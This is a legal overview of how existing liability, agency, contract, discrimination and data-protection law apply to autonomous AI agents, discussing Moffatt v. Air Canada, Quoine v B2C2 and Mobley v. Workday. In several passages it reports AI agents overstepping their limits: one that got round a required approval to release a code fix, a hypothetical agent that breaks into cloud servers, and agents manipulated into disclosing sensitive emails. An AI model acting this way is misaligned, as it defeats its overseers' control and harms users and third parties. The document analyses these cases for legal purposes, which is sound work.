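# How existing liability, privacy and administrative law handle autonomous AI agents

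## AI agents, the parties around them and the law that applies

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, with some independence, towards a goal that a person has set. It can send an email, change a database or pay a bill itself, whereas a chatbot that only writes text leaves any action to its reader. Businesses and public bodies now use AI agents to buy goods, screen job applicants, answer customers, write software and sort government files. Most of the legal disputes about them date from 2024 or later. Few statutes deal specifically with AI agents, and according to a 2026 article in the Solicitors Journal, no comprehensive liability regime covers them. Courts, tribunals and regulators therefore mostly apply existing law on agency, negligence, product liability, computer crime, the review of government decisions and the protection of personal data.

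A traveller might open a travel company's app and tell its assistant to book a flight to Lisbon and two hotel nights for under €600. A language model, a type of AI that reads and writes text, turns the request into steps. It then calls tools (ordinary code that searches fares, fills in forms or charges a card) and uses the results to choose the next step. If the first hotel is full, the assistant itself chooses another to try.

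Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) discussed AI agents with more than twenty members of the country's legal community in the spring of 2026. According to IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), the features that matter for liability are how long an agent runs without human intervention, how far it chooses its own plan, and what it can change in the world. What it can change depends largely on its tools. A travel assistant that can only search fares might waste the traveller's time, but if it also has a credit card, it can lose them money.

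Four parties stand around an AI agent.

| Party | In the trip example | What that party can control |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company that trained the model or built the assistant on it | Training, safety tests, built-in limits, warnings about known faults |
| Deployer | The travel company that put the assistant in its app | The tasks, tools and data the assistant gets, approval steps, monitoring |
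| User | The traveller | Instructions, spending limit, answers to approval requests |
| Third party | A small hotel, with no booking from the traveller, whose website collapses under the assistant's repeated requests | Very little beforehand; it can complain or sue afterwards |

Real supply chains are longer. IMDA divides the developer's role among the firms that train models, supply tools, run platforms for building agents and assemble the finished system. One company can also have several roles, and a developer that runs its own AI agents is also a deployer. Knowledge and control tend to belong to different firms. The firm that trained the model, for example, can change its basic behaviour but does not know how customers will use it, while the travel company has that knowledge but can do little about the model.

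### What makes an AI agent controllable

An AI agent is controllable when people can limit its permissions, see a record of its actions, and stop or reverse them. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) gives organisations that deploy AI agents practical guidance on this. According to Latham & Watkins' *Singapore AI Guidance* (2026), IMDA published the framework in January and issued a new version in May.

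The first step is to give the AI agent only the tools and data its task needs. A user should not be able to grant it more access than the user has. The Lisbon assistant needs to search fares and charge one card up to €600, but it does not need access to the traveller's inbox. IMDA recommends that each AI agent have its own identity, that the organisation record who delegated what to it, and that the system log its tool use. Without such a log, the parties to a dispute would have to guess what happened.

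An AI agent should need approval before it takes actions that are costly or hard to reverse, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. A user may also want to require approval for purchases above a set amount, such as €200. The last safeguard is a way to take the agent offline when it malfunctions and to undo what it did. How much can be undone depends on the task. The agent can move a calendar entry back, but it cannot unsend an email or recover a non-refundable fare.

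A person may direct every step an agent takes, approve only the critical steps, or read the log afterwards. IMDA concedes that constant supervision is impractical at scale, and that people who supervise a reliable system come to approve its requests out of habit.

An AI agent can also get round an approval rule. A member of IMDA's legal working group described an agent that had fixed a bug in a company's code. The head of engineering had to authorise the change but was off work in another time zone, and the agent found a workaround and released the fix anyway. A limit written in the instructions, such as "ask me first", works only if the model follows it, whereas a limit set on a payment card, such as a €600 ceiling, applies whatever the model does.

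In 2026, US Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, a bill that would set requirements for consumer products. Covered AI agents would need a user's documented, revocable authorisation, limited in scope, and would have to keep records of their actions, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*.

### Why nobody can sue the software

A defendant must have legal personality, meaning that the law treats it as a person, to owe a duty, face a claim or pay damages. In most jurisdictions, only human beings, companies and other recognised bodies have it, according to the Solicitors Journal. *Operational Agency* (2026), a law article on tracing fault in AI systems, classes AI as property, which has no rights or duties.

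Legal personality does not depend on intelligence, since a company with no staff has it and the most capable AI model does not. The difference makes practical sense because a company can own money and send a lawyer to court. AI agents can do neither, as the US law firm Frankfurt Kurnit points out in a June 2026 overview. Liability also disciplines people, because a human agent who misbehaves risks damages or prosecution, while software faces no such risk, as Riedl and Desai (2025) note in *AI Agents and the Law*.

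Each case therefore requires deciding which person is legally responsible. California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing in their defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The section creates no new liability, and defendants may still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, that something else caused it, or that another party shares the fault.

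Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors, whose article The Regulatory Review summarises, would go further and place legal duties directly on AI agents, without necessarily making them legal persons. That would give the software a standard to meet, but an injured claimant would still need to sue someone who can pay damages.

Lawyers who have studied the question at length mostly think existing law can cope, with reservations. The majority of IMDA's working group held that contract and negligence could deal with many cases after some adaptation. They worried more about proof, because the evidence is technical and the companies hold it, which hurts consumers most. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which brings together English practitioners and academics, issued a non-binding statement in July 2026. It too expects existing contract and tort principles to govern most cases, according to Mishcon de Reya's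 *AI and liability* (2026). (Tort is the law of civil wrongs other than breach of contract; negligence and product liability belong to it.)

### Agency law

In agency law, one person, the legal agent, acts for another, the principal, and the legal agent's authorised acts bind the principal. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of US case law, requires that both agree to the arrangement and that the legal agent work under the principal's control. Software cannot agree, and Kleinberger (2011) states the traditional rule that a computer program cannot be a legal agent, though scholars dispute how far that rule should hold. Courts can still borrow the rules on authority to decide which of an AI agent's acts bind the person it acts for.

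Actual authority covers what the principal told the legal agent to do and whatever the agent reasonably understands as part of the job. Riedl and Desai give the example of someone told to send a document for up to $100, to arrive by 10 a.m. Choosing a $95 courier over a $75 one is probably within authority, because the instructions left room for judgement. Spending $150 is not, and the person may owe the principal the extra $50. If an AI agent overspent instead, only the user, the deployer or the developer could bear that $50 loss.

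Under apparent authority, a principal is bound when its own conduct led an outsider reasonably to believe that the legal agent was authorised. Commonwealth lawyers call this ostensible authority, as does *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). If the travel company puts the assistant in its app under its own name, customers will argue that the assistant's statements are the company's, and an internal limit that no customer could see is a weak defence. Apparent authority can also continue after the company switches off the assistant's permissions. Under the American Law Institute's text, it lasts until outsiders no longer have good reason to believe that the legal agent is authorised.

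Ratification is approval after the event. If the assistant books a hotel that takes the trip to €750, and the traveller sees the price and stays there anyway, the traveller has probably ratified the booking. Silence alone may not be enough. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model instruction for US juries, requires "a conscious and affirmative decision" by someone who knows all the relevant facts. A reviewer who clicks through a hundred summaries a day may not meet that test.

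Vicarious liability makes a party liable for another person's wrong even if that party was not at fault. An employer, for example, is liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their work. The doctrine fits AI agents badly because it requires another person who did wrong. The Solicitors Journal reports that the UK Taskforce found it hard to apply directly to AI systems, although an employer may still be liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly at work.

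### Negligence

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care against a foreseeable risk. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant breached it by taking less care than a reasonable person in that position would have taken, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm is of a kind for which the law gives damages.

How much care is reasonable? Judge Learned Hand offered a formula in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a case about a drifting barge. A party is careless if it leaves out a precaution when

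B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. For an approval step before each payment, B is some engineering work plus a few seconds of the user's time. On the other side stand the chance of a wrong payment and the amount at risk. Strictly, P × L should count only the harm that the precaution would prevent, since an approval step that users click through without reading prevents little. With a new AI agent P is also hard to estimate, and a developer with good logs will know it better than one without.

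IMDA's working group tested the elements on a hypothetical case. Alice tells her AI agent to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight, and to ask her before any high-impact action. The document with her card details is on a cloud company's servers, which are down for maintenance. Alice is asleep and the agent can't reach her, so it breaks into the servers. The break-in prolongs the outage and exposes other people's files, and some of them become victims of identity theft.

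Every element of a negligence claim is hard to establish here. The firm that built the assistant may have too distant a relationship with the strangers to owe them a duty. Each firm may have tested its product sensibly, so that nobody breached a duty. Training, system design and Alice's instructions all shaped the result, and separating their effects would take expensive evidence. Hacking is also an unusual thing for a personal assistant to do, so the loss looks unforeseeable. If all these defences succeed, the cloud company and the strangers bear their own losses.

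The last defence, that the harm was unforeseeable, is weaker than it looks because courts generally require only the type of harm to be foreseeable, not the exact way it came about. A firm that runs an AI agent for trading can foresee financial loss, even if it never imagined the agent would steal from other accounts. Some members of the group also argued that the unpredictability is itself foreseeable, since everyone in the business knows these systems behave unpredictably. Taken to its limit, that argument would make almost any harm foreseeable, and the paper acknowledges that courts would still need a defined type of harm.

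A claimant's own carelessness can reduce the damages awarded. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes the UK Taskforce's examples, which include a user who ignores warnings or fails "to intervene when errors first emerged". A stop button therefore protects users, but it also lets defendants argue that a user who did not press it should receive less.

The economic loss rule is a further obstacle for claimants, who usually cannot recover purely financial loss in tort and must rely on their contracts. Developers, deployers and users can allocate risk by contract in advance, but a contract ordinarily binds only its parties, and the stronger party tends to write the terms. In the Alice case, the provider's terms made users responsible for everything the AI agent did.

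### Product liability

Product liability holds a manufacturer liable for harm caused by a defective product, often without proof of carelessness. A design defect makes the whole product line unreasonably dangerous, and US courts often ask whether a safer design was feasible. Frankfurt Kurnit expects claimants to point to missing guardrails, the lack of human approval for high-stakes actions, or a failure to test for foreseeable misuse. A manufacturer can also be liable for failing to warn of a risk, for instance that an AI agent may enter other companies' systems in ways that expose the deployer to lawsuits.

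Of the doctrines here, design defect bears most directly on controllability, because a missing permission limit or approval step can itself be the defect. But the doctrine applies only to products. Product liability law developed around physical goods, and US courts have not settled how far it covers software that acts by itself. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, expressly treats software and AI systems as products. Under the directive, claimants must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not fault.

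### Computer crime, public decisions and personal data

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) forbids intentional access to computers without authorisation. It matters for AI agents because they often log in to websites with a user's password, and the user's permission may not count as permission from the website's owner.

Government decisions come before the courts by a different route, judicial review. The court checks whether a statute gave the public body, and the particular official, the power to decide; whether the body gave the notice or hearing that the law required; and whether it considered the relevant facts and connected them rationally to the result. The court does not judge whether the decision was wise. In US federal courts the main statute is the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, under which judges set aside "arbitrary" or "capricious" action. An official who simply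 adopts an AI agent's verdict may have trouble showing who decided and why. A successful claimant normally gets the decision annulled but seldom gets damages.

Data protection law assigns duties by role. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the controller decides why and how to use personal data, and the processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The travel company would normally be the controller of its customers' data, and an outside firm that hosts the model for it would normally be a processor. If the host uses those data to train models for its own purposes, it becomes a controller for that use.

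Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Refusing a loan can have such an effect, but choosing a hotel falls well short of it. An organisation may make these decisions only where a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. Safeguards also apply, often including a right to have a human step in. Adding a human reviewer takes a decision outside the article only if the reviewer has real power to change the outcome.

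### Four questions for any dispute

The doctrines differ in what they require, but the same questions make cases under them comparable.

- Whose act was it? The answer may be the deployer that offered the AI agent, the user who instructed it, the developer that built it, or an official who signed what it produced. Several can answer for the same harm on different grounds.
- What did the claimant have to prove, and how far did the case get? A US court that refuses to dismiss a claim assumes for the moment that the alleged facts are true. A preliminary injunction rests on a likelihood of success. A settlement usually establishes no facts at all.
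- Who paid? The party that a court holds liable may recover the money from a supplier or an insurer, and sometimes the loss stays with the victim.
- Which design choice did the court or regulator examine? It may have looked at a permission, a log, an approval step or a means of stopping the AI agent. It may also have decided the case on the wording of a website or the terms of a contract, and then a developer learns little from the ruling about how to build the next one.

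## An airline is held to what its chatbot said

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay a passenger because its chatbot had misdescribed the refund rules. As far as the decision shows, the chatbot only answered questions, so it was not an AI agent. But the airline's main defence was that it was not liable for the chatbot's answer, and a company whose software also takes actions could make the same argument.

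Air Canada offers reduced fares to people who travel because of a death in the immediate family. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about them on 11 November 2022, the day their grandmother died, and took a screenshot of the answer. According to the chatbot, customers who had already travelled could still apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to a page stating that the airline refused requests made after the trip.

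Moffatt booked one flight from Vancouver to Toronto for $794.98 and another back for $845.38 (all sums are Canadian). An employee on the phone had said the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. Moffatt applied for the difference within a week and exchanged emails with the airline for months. In February 2023 an airline representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that Air Canada had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot, but the dispute continued.

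Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, and did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean, in his own words, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The airline's own version of the argument is no stronger, since a company is ordinarily responsible for what its employees tell customers at work. Rivers could reject the argument without agency law because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether on a fixed page or in a chat window.

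Moffatt had no lawyer and had not named a legal claim, but Rivers recognised negligent misrepresentation in the facts. This is a form of negligence in which someone carelessly gives false information and another person loses by relying on it. It is an exception to the economic loss rule, so a claimant can recover money without having suffered injury or property damage. Rivers went through the claim's five elements.

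- Duty of care: the airline owed one because it was selling a service to a consumer.
- Misleading statement: the chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's own policy page.
- Carelessness: the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It pointed out that the correct rule was on another page, but could not explain why customers should trust that page more, or check one part of the site against another.
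- Reasonable reliance: Moffatt had no reason to know which part of the site was right.
- Loss: Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare.

Rivers gave little reasoning for finding Air Canada careless. The airline had told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, and Rivers did not discuss whether anyone had tested or monitored it. The wrong answer and the lack of an explanation from the airline were enough for the finding. A company with test results and a record of corrections could at least have argued that it had taken care.

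Rivers then compared what Moffatt had paid with the cost of two flights at $380 each plus taxes and charges. The order was for $812.02: $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. (Two of the additions in the decision are wrong by $10 each, both in the airline's favour. On the tribunal's own figures the damages should have been $670.88.)

No court has to follow this ruling. Business Law Today points out that it came from a tribunal, not a court. The tribunal handles small claims informally, may accept evidence that a court would exclude, and decided this one without an oral hearing. An airline employee, not a lawyer, argued Air Canada's side. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list of legal scholars, Hedley (2024) called the ruling "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis, but expected many similar cases. The Canadian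 lawyer Barry Sookman, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), considers it an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

The ruling also leaves open whether a company's contract terms can exclude liability for its chatbot's answers. Air Canada relied on its tariff, the standard terms of its contract with passengers, but did not file the relevant part, so Rivers did not decide the question. A company that files its terms could raise the point again, and a public body might have defences that airlines do not.

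### Contracts that no human reads

An AI agent can also make the deal itself. A contract normally needs an offer and an acceptance, but in the United States, under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a buyer can't defeat a contract merely because nobody at either company intended that particular bargain. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted the Act. Under the version in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14*, a program can form a contract with a person or with another program, and two programs can do so "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the resulting terms.

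The Act calls the software an "electronic agent" but treats it as a tool of the person who uses it. The intention a contract needs comes from programming and using the tool. If a company's computer reorders stock when supplies run low, the order is the company's own act, as if a manager had signed it. The drafters had in mind software that stays within preset instructions. They foresaw that programs might one day learn and rewrite their instructions, and left courts to adapt the definition.

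Under Section 10 of the Act, a customer who types 70 instead of 7 into a shop's automated order form can cancel if the system gave no chance to catch or correct the error. The customer must report the error promptly, return the goods as instructed and not have benefited from them. Shops therefore have a reason to add a confirmation screen, which removes this right to cancel. The right covers only mistakes that a human makes when dealing with another party's software. If a buyer's own software makes the mistake, the buyer can cancel under Section 10 only if the parties had agreed on a procedure for catching errors, the buyer followed it, and the seller did not and so missed the error. Otherwise, the ordinary law of mistake applies.

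### A trade at 250 times the market price

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal applied that law to two programs. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also traded on it, supplying around 98% of the market-making orders, the standing offers to buy and sell that keep a market going. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords and forgot to update them in its own trading program. The program lost access to its price data and stopped placing new orders for ether, a cryptocurrency, against bitcoin. The list of open orders shrank over six days.

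On 19 April the exchange's software calculated that two traders who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. The seller was B2C2, a trading firm whose software normally based its prices on the orders on the exchange. Maxime Boonen, a director who had written almost all of that software, had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether so that it could keep running when there were too few orders. B2C2 sold 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin in thirteen trades, when the market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin per ether.

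Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, although its terms described a filled order as irreversible. B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine's central defence was unilateral mistake, under which a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a term and the other knew it. Singapore courts can also set a contract aside under a looser equitable rule if the other party should have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably.

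Four of the five judges ruled against Quoine. They held that a contract was formed when one algorithm accepted the other's offer, even though neither side knew of the trade beforehand. They found no mistake about a term of the contract, because both programs had worked as written and the traders had instead been wrong to assume that the exchange would function properly. That finding could have settled the main defence, but the judges also considered what B2C2 would have known if there had been a relevant mistake.

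Nobody at B2C2 knew of the trades as they happened, so the majority examined the state of mind of the programmer, Boonen. It asked whether he knew or should have known, when he wrote the fallback price, that only a mistaken trader would ever accept it, and whether he meant to profit from such a mistake. The relevant period ran from the programming until the contract was formed, so the test would also cover a firm that discovers a fault and lets its software keep running to exploit it.

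Boonen passed this test. He had lowered the fallback price twice, from a very high number to 50 bitcoin and then to 10, and had thought that a trade at that price was unlikely. The trial judge found his choice opportunistic but not sinister, and the appeal judges agreed. To foresee these trades, Boonen would have had to predict a "perfect storm" that began when someone else changed a password. The trades therefore stood, and Quoine was liable for breach of contract, with damages to be decided later. A separate claim for breach of trust failed.

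Jonathan Mance, the fifth judge, would have let Quoine undo the trades in equity. Any human trader who saw them would have known at once that something had gone fundamentally wrong, and Boonen's email the next morning, with a subject line beginning "Major Quoine database breakdown", showed that he did know. Nobody had argued that undoing the trades would harm an outsider who had relied on them. The majority answered that the parties had chosen to trade without a right to review each deal, and a court should not add one afterwards.

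Mance's approach helps a business that reads its logs promptly and reports problems, while the majority's gives it more reason to set a price limit before the software starts. The majority's view is more persuasive for professional traders, who can write such limits themselves, than for consumers, who may be unable to set them in a ready-made assistant.

The majority's test is also limited to deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input. An AI agent based on a language model may choose differently when given the same input twice, and no programmer wrote the rule behind a particular purchase. But the judges mentioned the knowledge of "the person running the algorithm" as well as the programmer's, so a later court could consider what the deployer or user knew.

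### A purchase at a price nobody approved

Suppose a café owner in the United States tells an AI agent to keep the café stocked with coffee beans and pay no more than $20 a kilo. The agent has a login for a wholesaler's website and the café's payment card. It has already placed fifteen orders of about $400 each, and the owner has paid for all of them. One night the wholesaler's pricing software lists the beans at $200 a kilo, and the agent orders 20 kilos for $4,000. Nobody at either business sees the order until morning.

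Under section 14, a contract can form without a human involved. A $20 limit cannot reasonably be read as giving actual authority for $200.

Apparent authority depends on what the owner's own conduct led the wholesaler to believe. A login, a card and fifteen paid orders suggest that the AI agent may buy beans, and the wholesaler could not see the limit. At $24 a kilo, the owner would probably have to pay. But only a reasonable belief counts, and at ten times the usual price, a wholesaler who gave it any thought would wonder whether the order was authorised. This test is hard to apply because nobody at the wholesaler held any belief when the order arrived. A court avoids the problem if it treats the AI agent purely as a tool, because the order is then the owner's own act and a limit the wholesaler never saw makes no difference.

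The owner could also plead mistake, but this plea fails on the Singapore majority's reasoning, which a US court could consider but need not follow. The owner's belief that the AI agent would respect its limit is an assumption about how the owner's own software works, much like the traders' assumption about Quoine's exchange. The plea would have a better chance if the wholesaler had set the price to catch careless software, or had noticed the error before the order and left it uncorrected. Mance's approach would help the owner more if the wholesaler recognised the mistake in the morning, before shipping the beans. An owner who knows the price and serves the coffee anyway has probably ratified the purchase.

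That leaves a claim against the company that supplied the AI agent. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) explains that a court might treat that company as the customer's legal agent and hold it liable for exceeding its authority. A job applicant has used a related theory against the maker of hiring software. The company's terms of service may well provide otherwise. A $500 limit on the card would have prevented the dispute by allowing the usual order and blocking this one.

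### Can software be a legal agent?

Commentary in the American Law Institute's Restatement describes computer programs, "at present", as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them" rather than as legal agents. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) observes that "at present" leaves room for a different rule, and that the commentary cites only one article in support and omits earlier scholars who disagreed.

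The scholars Kolt cites disagree about whether agency law suits autonomous software. Matthew Scherer thinks it does, because it already allows for legal agents who use judgement and sometimes depart from instructions. Samir Chopra and Laurence White argue that the case for agency law grows stronger as software becomes more autonomous. Simon Chesterman believes agency law is least useful for the most autonomous software, because a principal is not liable for acts beyond the agent's actual or apparent authority. Matthew Oliver warns that agency law could give businesses an incentive to control their software less, because a principal's liability for a legal agent's wrongs depends on its control over that agent.

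Treating software as a tool explains both cases well. Air Canada's chatbot was part of its website, and B2C2's program did what Boonen had written it to do. But neither case involved software that chose its own way to a goal. Under the tool approach, the café's owner bears the whole $4,000, whereas a court applying agency law would at least consider what the wholesaler could reasonably have believed. The tool approach gives whoever uses an AI agent a strong reason to limit it, but it is somewhat harsh on a user who set a sensible limit that the product ignored.

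Kolt uses agency law as a guide to designing and regulating AI agents, and does not ask courts to apply it to them directly. Under agency law, a human agent must interpret instructions as the principal would reasonably want, and must sometimes ask for clarification. Riedl and Desai likewise find that law and computer science both face the problem of incomplete instructions. Kolt discusses one possible remedy, which is to train AI agents to be uncertain about their users' aims so that they ask more often. The usual ways of disciplining human agents work poorly on AI agents, partly because people cannot monitor software as fast as it works. Kolt therefore recommends better records of what AI agents do, and suggests allocating liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who can pay for it.

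Kolt's approach leads to much the same results in the two cases. Air Canada could have corrected its chatbot and could afford $812. Quoine started the chain of events by forgetting an update. The approach also explains why records matter, since the proof of what the chatbot said was a screenshot the passenger happened to take. But it takes more work than Rivers's short answer about the website, because somebody has to find out what each company could have changed.

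Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, focuses on developers, who continue to have extensive and mostly hidden influence over AI agents that supposedly act for their users. Lee calls these developers "shadow principals" and argues that agency law lacks adequate tools for dealing with them but should be adapted rather than abandoned. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, had already used the term for developers, platform providers and advertisers whose aims an AI system may reflect.

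*Moffatt* is compatible with Lee's argument but does little to prove it. The decision does not mention who built the chatbot, and the passenger won without knowing. *Quoine* involved no shadow principal, because a director of B2C2 had written the software for B2C2's own purposes. The majority's test was workable there because the programmer's knowledge was also the company's. Lee's objection is strongest when a company buys an AI agent, because the developer may know things the company does not. If a developer had trained a sales agent to exploit buyers' errors, a court that considered only the programmer's knowledge might cancel the contracts of a shop that knew nothing about the scheme, while a court that considered only the shop's knowledge would let the scheme succeed.

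*AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, goes further and argues that AI agents cannot fulfil the duties of a legal agent, which include loyalty to the principal and obedience to lawful instructions. It cites a 2026 test in which most of 23 language models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. It also cites AI agents that disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal data after someone other than the owner made a request sound urgent.

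These failures are good evidence against trusting an AI agent as one would trust a lawyer or a broker. They would not have changed either case, because a legal agent owes loyalty and obedience to its principal, and Moffatt and B2C2 were outsiders suing a company. B2C2's program followed its instructions exactly and still sold ether at 250 times the market price. These duties matter more between a user and the supplier of an AI agent. A supplier is a company, so it can owe loyalty and pay damages for disloyalty, as in the arrangement Stanford Law School describes. Cheong and colleagues doubt that this works, because several firms shape an AI agent's behaviour, none of them alone fits the role of legal agent, and the user has no contract with most of them.

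In both cases liability fell on a business that used software, and no separate developer took part in either case. Quoine and B2C2 had written their own programs. If Air Canada bought its chatbot from a supplier, it could try to recover the $812.02 under their contract, and the supplier's incentive to build a more accurate chatbot would depend largely on the terms of that contract.

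## A job applicant sues the maker of hiring software

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's recruiting software, and says they all rejected him. He sued in February 2023, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*. The only defendant in *Mobley v. Workday* is Workday, which developed the software. As of early December 2026, no court has found that the software discriminated against anyone. The judge has decided only which claims can go ahead and who can join the suit.

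In the main ruling so far, *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out Mobley's account. She had to assume it was true because Workday had asked the court to dismiss the case. Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. His CV says that he graduated in 1995 from Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men. He would find an advertisement on a site such as LinkedIn, click through to a Workday page on the employer's website, and upload his CV. Many employers also required a Workday-branded assessment or personality test, and Mobley alleges that people with depression tend to do worse on these. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection at 1:50 a.m. Hewlett Packard rejected him for a job whose requirements matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor.

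Mobley alleges that Workday's tools were trained on biased data and determine who gets past the first stage of hiring. Workday's website advertised that its software could save time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". A tool that rejects applicants without a recruiter's involvement could count as a simple AI agent because it takes an action, unlike one that only shows a recruiter a score. The two sides disagree about which kind Workday sells.

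Suing the vendor helped Mobley use the pattern in his rejections. A single rejection proves almost nothing about an employer, but all the employers used Workday, and Lin compared the 100 rejections to a hundred qualified applicants like Mobley all failing at one company. That pattern would have been much harder to use in a suit against any one employer. But suing Workday was difficult because US discrimination law does not mention software vendors.

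### An employer's agent

Mobley relied on three federal statutes: Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, sex and other grounds; the Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967, which protects people aged 40 and over; and the Americans with Disabilities Act. All three apply to employers and employment agencies, and Workday said it was neither.

The court dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 because it contained too few facts to show that Workday was an employment agency, Proskauer reports. Mobley tried again, adding that Workday was an agent of the employers or an indirect employer. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these statutes, filed a brief on his side arguing that Workday was an employment agency, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green.

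In July 2024 Lin rejected the employment agency theory for good. The statutes define an employment agency as a business that regularly "procures" employees for an employer, which means finding them. Mobley had found the jobs himself, and Workday's software screened him only after he had decided to apply, which does not count as procuring.

The agent theory succeeded. Each statute defines "employer" to include "any agent of" an employer. Workday argued that these words make employers liable for their agents but do not make the agents liable. Lin held that Workday had raised this argument too late and that it was wrong anyway, because a law that forbids employers to discriminate and counts their agents as employers also forbids the agents to discriminate.

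To decide which outside companies count as agents, federal appeals courts elsewhere had asked whether the employer delegated a function that employers traditionally perform. In a 1982 case, for example, the Second Circuit held a benefits administrator liable for using mortality tables that led to higher retirement payments for men. Lin reasoned that rejecting applicants is also a traditional function of employers, since refusing to hire is one of the main things the statutes regulate. Workday's advertising and the rejections in the middle of the night made it plausible that employers had delegated this function to Workday.

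Workday's use of software made no difference. Otherwise, Lin pointed out, the benefits administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculation. Lin also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that knows its tool screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, when the employers using the tool do not. The lawyer accepted that an employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew. It therefore appeared that nobody would be liable unless the vendor could be liable as an agent.

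The rule does not cover most software companies. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over forty, the employer has made the decision, and the spreadsheet's maker is not its agent. Neither is the company whose email service delivers the rejections. By Mobley's account, Workday's tools take part in the decision by recommending some applicants and rejecting others, rather than just applying the employer's criteria by rote.

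Many products fall between these examples. An employer that automatically rejects anyone without a driving licence has written the rule itself, so the vendor is in a similar position to the spreadsheet company. If the employer instead rejects everyone with a match score below 60, it has chosen the threshold, but the vendor's model determines who falls below it. Lin's reasoning suggests that the second vendor could be an agent.

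The ruling is somewhat at odds with general agency law, under which a principal is expected to control its agent. The Ninth Circuit had earlier refused to hold individual supervisors personally liable, partly because employers control their staff closely enough to correct them. Lin distinguished that case partly because nobody had alleged that customers tightly controlled Workday's tools. A court hearing a contract dispute would therefore have little reason to borrow her test. Lin also did not need to decide whether software can be a legal agent, because the agent in this case is a company.

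### Discrimination without intent

Mobley's surviving federal claims are for disparate impact, meaning that a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group. Suppose 1,000 people under forty and 1,000 people over forty apply for jobs, and a screening tool passes 300 of the younger group and 150 of the older. The model might have learned to mark down early graduation dates. The claimant does not have to prove that anyone intended that result, but must show a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible, and prove that it caused the disparity. Under Title VII, the defendant can still win by showing that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. In age cases, a reasonable factor other than age is enough.

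This suits software, which has no intentions to prove, and the court doesn't have to examine a programmer's state of mind, as it did in *Quoine*. Mobley also claimed intentional discrimination, but Lin dismissed that claim because he had alleged no facts showing that Workday wanted its tools to discriminate. Knowing that a tool has a discriminatory effect is not enough to establish intent. Lin allowed Mobley to ask to restore the claim if evidence of intent emerges.

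At this stage, Mobley only had to allege facts that made disparate impact plausible. The practice he challenged was the use of Workday's tools to screen applicants, and Lin accepted that the tools might share a discriminatory component even though employers configured them differently. Mobley's 100 rejections suggested a disparity, and their number and timing, together with research on biased algorithms, suggested that the tools had caused it.

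At trial, the claimants would need much more evidence, including a comparison of how often the tools pass people from different groups, because one person's run of rejections can happen without bias. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that the claimants, citing a Workday witness, say employers received over 356 million applications through the software in 2024 and made over 27 million job offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If each application had that average chance and the results were independent, 100 applications in a row would fail roughly once in 2,700 tries. But one person's applications are not independent, because they share much the same CV, and some of the millions of applicants will have such a run by chance.

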